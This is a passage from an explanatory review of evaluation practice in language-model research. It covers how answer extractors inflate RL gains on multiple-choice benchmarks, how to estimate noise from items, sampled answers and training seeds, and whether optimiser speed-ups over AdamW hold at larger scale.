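On 500 questions from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The difference of 20.8 points was the format gain, which made up 68% of the 30.6 points.

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. Other extractors gave very different results on the same outputs:

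| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clearly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, mostly where the model had written out a whole option on its own line, and this raised the base model's score from 78.4% to 87.0%. Language models that read the outputs for a sample of 80 questions found both models right 90% of the time. The training may therefore have added almost nothing on this benchmark.

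Lyu pooled 46 such comparisons on ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Each comparison combines a base model and its trained version with one benchmark, one prompt and one extractor. They cover four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which the trained version had RL on mathematics. The average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. Format gain made up 82% of the total reported gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

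RL changed where the models wrote their answers. Among multiple-choice outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% contained a box for the base models and 58.3% for the trained models. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%. On free-form mathematics problems, both groups boxed at least 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor found, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

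### How far the 82% extends

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 outputs without being shown which model had written them or which answer was correct, and a third settled disagreements. Their readings put the format share at 77%. The readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the outputs in which it had found a letter. They also included answers that the extractor had missed, and the trained models' missed answers were right more often (52% against 39%), which explains the lower share. The sample is too small to show a real difference between 77% and 82%, and no person has checked the readings.

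Lyu included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. This makes sense for dividing a gain into parts, but it favours cases where the extractor helped the trained model. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

The choice of extractor matters more. Two box-only extractors account for 89% of the total reported gain, and their developers don't use them on these benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also searches for letters in the text, gives a share of 56% on its own comparisons. The 82% is therefore not an estimate for published results. SimpleRL-Zoo reported an MMLU gain of 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Lyu used different prompts and settings and can't say how much of that gain came from format. The problem could still be common, because in Lyu's survey of 18 recent releases, at least 13 of 17 multiple-choice results outside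 the training domain came from extracting answers from generated text.

The format share also depends on the prompt. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MMLU, Lyu replaced the default system message with another request for a boxed letter. The format share was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the two main prompts. With the new message, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of outputs, and the trained model in 24%. Among readable answers, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from giving readable answers more often, which Lyu does not count as format gain.

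The pattern disappeared on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, where the format share was 2%, with an interval of −19% to 20%. The base model already boxed 99% of its answers when asked to, and the trained model boxed only 15% when not asked. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had stated that a share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But this pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and developer, so size may not be the reason.

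A fixed extractor can also make training look harmful. In a pilot on 100 questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's outputs but only 53 of the trained model's, and measured accuracy fell by 19 points. On the answers it found, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% compared with 73.8% for the base model.

Lyu found almost no format gain for box-only extractors on mathematics, but other training runs may differ. According to Lyu, *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) found that, within the training domain, most of the gain measured by a strict scorer came from its scores catching up with those of a more lenient scorer.

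### When learning a format is a real improvement

Learning a format is useful when the user needs it. A company whose software accepts only boxed answers benefits from a model that always uses the box, even if it solves no more problems than before. That company should use the strict extractor's score. But a gain in that score doesn't show that training improved reasoning or knowledge, because the model may be giving the same answers in a new format.

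Learning to finish an answer is a more substantial improvement than learning to put the answer in a box. If a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit without giving an answer, neither an extractor nor a human reader can recover one. Training that fixes this makes the model more useful, though it may not make it better at mathematics. If one solved example in the prompt also fixes the problem, the main benefit of training is that users no longer have to find and include one.

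Chandak and colleagues argue that RL hasn't given a model new reasoning abilities if it mainly teaches the model to work with the evaluation format. This is a fair objection to a claim about reasoning, but it doesn't make the training worthless. Shao and colleagues suggest that prompts bring out only some of the behaviours that RL can easily strengthen, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that RL still beat the best example.

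A learned format can also become a drawback, because a model that always boxes its answers may keep doing so when a user asks for something else. The title of *Learned Reporting Preferences* refers to this conflict. Researchers can test for it by requesting several formats and checking how often the model follows each request.

### A procedure for fair scoring

Scoring the models fairly takes little compute compared with training them. Lyu's main experiment used about 30 GPU-hours to generate 192 sets of outputs, and rescoring those outputs with another extractor needed no GPU.

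1. Choose a few reasonable prompts before testing, such as the developer's recommended prompt, one that states the required format and one with solved examples. Try all of them on every model, and use separate validation problems to pick the best for each.
2. Print the exact text that each model receives, including anything the chat template adds.
3. Use the sampling settings that each model's developer recommends, and raise the length limit until few answers reach it.
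4. Save every output in full.
5. Score the saved outputs with two extractors, one that accepts only the required format and one that accepts any clearly stated answer. Name both, and report how often each finds an answer for each model.
6. Read some of the outputs in which the extractors disagree or find nothing.

A reasonable prompt is one that someone could have chosen without seeing test scores. The lorem ipsum prompt wouldn't qualify, but its result shows how far the default prompt can be from the best one. Researchers should also report scores with one prompt shared by all models, because some users will never change the default.

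Before training anything, researchers can measure how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's output. This early check is especially useful because, if the extractor misses a third of the answers, they can fix the prompt or the extractor first. Otherwise, much of the training may teach the model a format that they could have requested with one sentence in the prompt.

These checks can change both the comparison between two training methods and the gain over the base model. In this invented example, researchers score a base model, a copy trained with GRPO and a copy trained with a new method, M.

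| Model | Default prompt, box only (%) | Default prompt, any stated answer (%) | Best prompt for each model, any stated answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| GRPO | 62 | 65 | 66 |
| M | 67 | 67 | 67 |

With the default prompt and an extractor that accepts only boxed answers, the model trained with M leads the base model by 22 points. Accepting any stated answer reduces the lead to 12, so 10 points came from formatting. Better prompts reduce it to 7, which is the gain that neither prompting nor a better extractor could provide. M's lead over GRPO shrinks from 5 points to 1, because M was mostly better at teaching the model to box its answers.

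## Telling a gain from noise

In the last example, M scored 67% and GRPO scored 66% under fair scoring. A lead that small could disappear if the researchers repeated the experiment. They could repeat it in several ways, each of which averages out a different source of variation.

| Source | Why the score changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The model chooses its words partly at random | More answers to each item |
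| Test items | Another equally suitable set of items might be easier or harder for the model | More items |
| Training seed | The seed sets the order of the data and other random choices | More training runs of each method |
| Base model | The method helps some base models more than others | More base models |

Variation between answers, items and seeds affects statistical validity. Differences between base models affect external validity, but they also affect statistical validity when a paper reports an average over models.

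### Test items and sampled answers

If a model answers each of n items once and gets a share p of them right, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 30% accuracy on the 30 problems of an AIME competition, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. At 80% accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500, it is 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 30% on AIME is consistent with an underlying accuracy anywhere from roughly 14% to 46%.

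These figures combine the luck of which items are on the test with the luck of which answers the model gives. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two:

variance of the score = (V_items + V_answers / K) / n

- V_items is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item.
- V_answers is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed item.
- K is the number of answers the model gives to each item.

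Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_items 1/12 and V_answers 1/6. Using two answers per item instead of one then cuts the variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. On 30 items, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one answer each to 5.3 with unlimited answers. Ninety items with one answer each would also give a standard error of 5.3 points.

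Treating repeated answers as separate items hides this limit. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, a researcher might put n = 1,920 into the simple formula and report a standard error of 1.1 points, when the correct figure in Miller's example is still about 5.4 points.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers but can increase V_items. At temperature zero, a model always answers a true-or-false question correctly if it had a 60% chance of doing so before, and never does if it had a 40% chance. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this triples V_items from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

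The formulas also hold only if the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, so a model can get several answers wrong because of a single passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was about three times the value from the simple formula.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models that each score 80% on MATH-500 have a standard error of 1.8 points apiece. If they had taken different tests, the error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. When they take the same test, a hard set of items lowers both scores, and part of the noise cancels:

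SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. At r = 0.5, the error of the difference is 1.8 points, no larger than the error of either score alone.

Researchers can also calculate the paired standard error by counting the problems that only one copy solved. In the first section's example, the GRPO copy solved 100 of 200 problems and the M copy solved 108. Suppose M solved 29 problems that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved 21 that M missed. The standard error is then about √(29 + 21)/200, or 3.5 points, instead of 5 points without pairing. The 95% interval for the difference is −3 to +11 points instead of −6 to +14, which still includes zero.

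Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. For many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference was close to the error of a single score, as in the example with r = 0.5. Pairing removes much of the noise from items, so what remains comes mostly from sampled answers, and averaging several answers helps more than it would for a single score. On HumanEval, with 164 programming problems and accuracy around 50%, the smallest difference that reaches the usual 5% significance level shrinks as follows:

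| Comparison | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 8 |
| Paired, many answers | 2–4 |

More answers per item can't make up for having too few items. M may be better than GRPO on geometry and worse on algebra, and a test that happens to contain a lot of geometry will favour M however many answers each model gives. Wang makes a similar point about training curves, which show scores at successive steps of training. Even if one curve stays above another throughout, the curves can't show how much noise comes from the choice of items, because every point on both uses the same items.

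Comparing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level will still produce about two false positives on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that rankings need both pairing of results by question and a correction for the number of comparisons.

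### Nine models, 20 evaluation runs each

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how much this noise affects published work on reasoning. They used nine released models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and five models trained from it with RL. They tested each model 20 times on AIME 2024, the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC competition and MATH-500, changing only the seed for sampling answers.

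Pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run, with the largest swings on the two competitions. On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points. The paper calls the 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but its results table mostly gives standard deviations of 2 to 7 points for the competitions, so the larger figures make more sense as the spread between low and high runs.

Averages of one or two AIME runs were very unstable. Averages of ten were much steadier, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Some of the papers they examined reported AIME scores from a single run, while DeepSeek used 64.

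Averaging ten runs reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of items. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation between runs of 4.8 points. At that accuracy, the total standard error for one run on 30 items is 8.3 points. The choice of items therefore contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the sampling noise from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the total standard error only from 8.3 to 6.9.

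Sampling settings also changed the scores. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 moved a model's average by up to 15 points, and varying top-p, which excludes unlikely words, moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning both settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests.

Even the hardware seemed to matter. Across five computing clusters, one model's AIME 2024 average varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Some of this could be chance. If each average came from ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest averages from five identical clusters would still differ by about 4.4 points. Testing both methods on the same machine removes hardware differences from the comparison.

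### Which published gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models on six mathematics benchmarks, running each model ten times on each competition and three times on each of the larger tests. The table shows how many points some of these models gained over the model each started from.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
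| Open-RS1 (RL) | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| STILL-3 (RL) | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL (RL) | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR (RL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
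| OpenThinker (fine-tuning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but when re-measured, the models were hardly better than R1-Distill. Of the models trained with RL from R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust gains across benchmarks. They found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but that case is less clear because its 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times the standard error from answer sampling. The gain looks weaker when the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems is also included.

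RL on the Qwen2.5 models produced real gains, especially on the larger tests, but most of the resulting models still fell short of Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe Open-Reasoner-Zero as the exception that beat them on every benchmark, although in their table it is 3.3 points behind on Minerva. The fine-tuned models, including OpenThinker, kept most of their gains on AIME 2025. But OpenThinker learned from answers written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning is a better method than RL.

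LIMR and Oat-Zero gained a lot on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. This is plausible, because the partial-prompt test showed signs that the base model of LIMR and Oat-Zero had memorised some of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 ones. But each competition has only 30 problems, so the difference could also be due to chance. Seeing the same pattern in several models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same problems and a chance difference between the two sets could affect them all.

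Each of these released models came from one final training run. Testing such a model 20 times gives a precise score for that model, but it doesn't show whether the method would produce an equally good model again.

### How much the training seed matters

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, August 2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had switched off random sampling of answers, so the differences came from training.

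They put the error from test items at ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. Their ratio compares a 7.7-point range with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error from items is about 1.7 points, and the training standard deviation is about two and a half times that.

Better data selection, a better corpus and a changed training schedule had all seemed to matter, but each of these effects was smaller than 7.7 points, and the researchers withdrew five conclusions. They kept one effect, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second training phase, because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models. One of the three models scored low partly because it failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

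Training was much steadier in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a report on the OpenThoughts-Agent project. The researchers ran RL three times on an 8-billion-parameter model that carries out programming and terminal tasks. The average scores differed by 1.6 points on the core benchmarks and by 2.0 on the others. The runs were near-replicates. The researchers saved the models at different steps and changed the learning rate in one run, and both differences would tend to widen the spread. But all three runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the spread excludes any variation from the fine-tuning stage.

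Raoof and colleagues also tested one of the three models twice. Its scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a finance test with 50 tasks. Much of the variation on individual benchmarks therefore came from testing. They conclude that RL's gain of about 5 points on the core benchmarks is unlikely to be noise.

Other recent studies fall between these two, and the amount of noise depends on the model, the method and the test:

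- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), RL on code gave a standard deviation between seeds below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion one.
- In *SD-Search* (2026), it was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with thousands of questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with 125, which suggests that much of the apparent seed noise there was answer noise.
- In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), LoRA varied by 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks, while three runs of a new method ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% on a fifth.
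- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents worked to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, most standard deviations were 1 to 3 points, but the largest was 6.9.

Using the same seed for both methods doesn't remove the noise between runs. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) describes four models retrained with the same seed on the same GPUs. All four ended with different weights than before, and one scored 4.7 points lower.

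A significant difference on the test items doesn't show that the training method caused it either. When Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed, significant differences appeared on one question-answering benchmark more often than expected by chance. The test correctly detected that the models differed, but the difference came from the seed.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation of 4.4. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.4 to 5.0 for the standard deviation of 0.8 points that Raoof and colleagues found on the core benchmarks. In *CRAX* (2026), a study of RL outside language models, three runs happened to agree closely on two tasks, which made the noise look too small. The interval became wider when the researchers ran 20.

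### How many training runs a gain needs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the standard formula for planning the number of runs:

runs per method ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

- σ is the standard deviation between training seeds.
- Δ is the true gain that the experiment should detect.
- 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

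| Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs for a 1-point gain | Runs for a 2-point gain | Runs for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 393 | 99 | 16 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The numbers hold only if researchers know σ. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need more.

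A few runs can be enough to show a real gain when the noise is low. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two ways of preparing a vision-language model for GRPO and reported averages of 69.6% and 67.5% over three seeds each. The 2.1-point lead is about 3.3 times its standard error, and it appeared in all three runs.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, which reduced the runs needed from 56 to about 7. The 4-bit format also changes the training recipe, so a gain measured with it may not hold in the usual format.

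### Dividing a limited budget

A single formula can combine all four sources. Suppose researchers run two methods on m base models, with s training seeds per method on each model, and test every trained model on the same n items with k answers per item. The variance of the average gain is approximately

σ_model² / m + 2σ_seed² / (m·s) + σ_item² / n + 2σ_answer² / (m·s·k·n)

- σ_model is how much the true gain varies between base models.
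- σ_seed is how much one method's score varies between training seeds.
- σ_item is how much the gain varies from item to item.
- σ_answer is the noise in a single answer.

The factor of 2 appears in the terms where each method adds its own noise. Each term shrinks only when the numbers in its denominator grow, so adding test items does not reduce the noise from seeds or base models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found the same limit in tests where language models grade the answers, where adding items does not reduce disagreement between graders over which system is better.

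Suppose σ_model is 3 points and σ_seed is 2 points. For the other terms, Miller's example has σ_item² = 1/9 and σ_answer² = 1/6, with scores running from 0 to 1. The table shows the standard error for two kinds of claim. For a claim about one particular base model, the σ_model term is left out.

| Plan | Training runs | Error for one base model (points) | Error for base models in general (points) |
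|---|---|---|---|
| 1 base model, 1 seed, 500 items, 1 answer | 2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| The same with 4 answers per item | 2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| The same with 5,000 items instead | 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| The same with 4 seeds instead | 8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 base models, 1 seed each | 8 | 4.1 for each | 2.9 |
| 4 base models, 1 seed each, only 30 items | 8 | 12.5 for each | 8.3 |

Testing usually takes much less compute than training, so it makes sense to improve the test first. Where more items exist, adding them is a better use of compute than collecting more answers to the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, and its budget plan added items first. Competitions such as AIME have no more items to add, so researchers have to combine several competitions.

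Improving the test stops being worthwhile once training noise dominates. If the testing error is a third of the training error, removing it would reduce the total error by only about 5%. The remaining budget should then go to more training runs, and which runs to add depends on the claim. With eight runs split evenly between two methods, using four seeds on one base model gives the best estimate for that model, while using one seed on each of four base models gives the best estimate of the average effect across models.

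### When one training run can be defended

The table of required runs implies that, with one run per method, the true gain should be about four times the standard deviation between seeds to be detectable. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, as for the 32-billion-parameter code model, a single pair of runs can reveal a 2-point gain. If it is 4.4 points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, the gain would have to be about 17 points.

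Researchers can estimate seed noise from earlier runs if the model, method and test are similar. They can also repeat only part of an experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained one model per setting, then chose a setting that had looked especially variable in earlier work and retrained it five times. This is a sensible compromise, but according to the paper, the five runs used an earlier recipe and resampled the training documents from one shared pool. They could therefore understate the noise in the other settings.

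A single run is also enough when the claim doesn't depend on what other runs would do. A company choosing between two finished models only needs to know which is better, so only the noise from testing matters. One run can also show that something is possible. If a base model never solves a certain kind of puzzle but solves most of them after training, that run shows the training can work. More runs are needed only to estimate how often it works.

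None of this justifies trusting a 1-point lead from one run of each method, like M's 67% against GRPO's 66%. If the standard deviation between seeds were 1 point, the researchers would need about 16 runs of each method to detect a true 1-point lead. If they can do only three of each, they can report all six scores and say that they could not distinguish the methods. Reporting only the best run of each would bring back the selection bias of an unfair hyper-parameter search.

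## Checking that the gain holds at larger scale

A gain that is consistent across many training runs can still shrink or vanish on a larger model. Researchers usually develop methods on small models because large ones take much more compute to train. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large is trained on ten times as much data, which takes about 100 times the compute.

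Pre-training optimisers are a useful case because several groups have tested the same claims at different scales. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. A weight's gradient shows how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, here the error in predicting the next token.

### What the optimisers do and how to measure a speed-up

AdamW, the usual choice for language models, treats every weight separately. For each one it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and then updates the weight w:

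w_new = w − η · m/√v − ηλw

- η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size.
- λ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weight slightly at every step.

Muon and SOAP treat the weights of a layer as a matrix. Muon averages the gradients and then makes the update about equally strong in every independent direction of the matrix. Directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 both end up near 1, which keeps a few directions from dominating the update. SOAP rotates the gradient to axes along which its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back. Both optimisers need more computation per step than AdamW.

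A new optimiser's speed-up is the ratio of the training tokens D that the two optimisers need to reach the same loss:

speed-up = D_AdamW / D_new

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) estimated this ratio from complete training runs. It fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at several amounts of data, and used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimiser. For example, with 520 million parameters, the AdamW model reached a loss of 2.958 with 42 billion tokens and 2.913 with 85 billion. Muon reached 2.900 with 85 billion. Judging by the earlier doublings, another doubling of the data would lower AdamW's loss by about 0.032. Muon's loss was 0.013 lower than AdamW's, which is equivalent to about 0.4 of a doubling, or a speed-up of roughly 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3.

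Such small differences in loss make speed-ups sensitive to tuning. If poor settings raised AdamW's loss by 0.013 in this example, an optimiser no better than AdamW would appear 1.3 times as fast.

### Eleven optimisers tuned in three phases

Developers of new optimisers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines explained much of this. Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the peak learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

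They compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of data ranged from one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Because full tuning at every size would have cost too much, they worked in three phases:

1. In six small settings, they varied one hyper-parameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated until nothing helped.
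2. They identified the hyper-parameters whose best values changed with model size or data, and tuned only those in six more settings.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts these values from model size and data, and used it for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

To check the predicted settings, they ran the full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters with the usual amount of data. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

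Settings other than the learning rate also mattered. In one search on the 300-million-parameter model, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Muon reached 3.224 at that size, so Muon's lead would have been 0.074 instead of 0.039 if AdamW had kept its initial settings. Even similar optimisers needed different values. Lion, which resembles AdamW but uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

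The table shows final losses for some of the tuned models. Lower is better.

| Parameters | Data (multiple of usual) | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1 | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.487 |
| 130 million | 8 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 520 million | 1 | 3.110 | 3.073 | 3.079 |
| 520 million | 8 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 2.899 |

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. Muon, SOAP and the other matrix-based optimisers did best, at about 1.3 times AdamW's speed for models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast, no better than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. Their lower loss also no longer improved benchmark scores. With eight times the usual data, AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten benchmarks, Muon 66.98% and NAdamW 66.70%.

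The best optimiser also depended on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues report that SOAP overtakes Muon at eight times the usual amount, but their losses there differed by at most 0.002. SOAP also won on both models tested at 16 times the usual amount, which is stronger evidence.

Rankings also changed during training, because the loss drops by different amounts for different optimisers as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run still has a high learning rate, so it isn't equivalent to a complete run on half the data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

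A comparison can be misleading even after careful tuning if something else in the code changes the best settings. The paper introducing the optimiser Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speed-up over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

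### Why another benchmark found different winners

For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. Both are relatives of AdamW that smooth out noise in the gradients. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but in their experiments Muon beat MARS.

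Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 20,000 to 130,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimisers that average out the noise. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew.

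Tuning is the other likely cause. For each model size, Semenov and colleagues tuned most settings on runs of about the usual length and kept them for longer runs. They used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 on mid-sized models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best. When Semenov and colleagues separately tested five learning rates, SOAP and their version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so the optimum for both may be higher. Neither group reran the other's protocol, so we don't know the relative importance of batch size and tuning.

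Semenov and colleagues also showed that default settings can determine how optimizers rank. SOAP's developers had reported that it beat AdamW. On a model with 583 million parameters and batches of 2 million tokens, AdamW beat SOAP after three changes: a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate that fell to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, and the removal of an extra term from the loss. The name "Muon" also covered two algorithms, the original without weight decay on the layers' weight matrices and a version with it. Adding the weight decay greatly improved the results.

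### Evidence that the speed-up lasts

Qiu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (December 2025) that the speed-up shrinks only when researchers scale the hyper-parameters incorrectly. They tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters, then used two rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size.

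The learning rate is set by the maximal update parameterisation (muP), which chooses each layer's rate so that one update changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any model width (the number of values passed between layers). For AdamW, the rate is proportional to 1/width. Muon already controls the size of its updates, so its rate for the main layers does not change with width.

The other rule makes the share of each weight removed per step proportional to 1/width. That share is ηλ in AdamW's formula. Since muP already makes η proportional to 1/width, AdamW follows the rule with a constant λ. With Muon, η stays constant, so λ has to be proportional to 1/width instead. If the width triples and λ doesn't change, Muon's weight decay becomes three times as strong as the rule recommends.

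Qiu and colleagues tested both rules. On the larger models, doubling or halving the scaled values did not improve results for AdamW or the optimizers compared with it. When they instead made both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay proportional to 1/width, Muon's speed-up on the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell below 1.1.

Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a smaller but lasting advantage. On models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters, Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach a target loss, a speed-up of about 1.11 to 1.18 times. The advantage stayed constant or grew with larger batches. However, if both optimisers followed the same learning-rate schedule, they reached the target at different points in it, and Wen and colleagues warn against such mid-training comparisons.

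In July 2026, NVIDIA published much larger comparisons in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). One used a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 billion and 8 billion, respectively). Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both.

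The benchmark results were mixed. The table gives average scores as percentages. The 30-billion-parameter models used the same batch size, but Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's on the larger model.

| Benchmarks | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62.22 | 62.23 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
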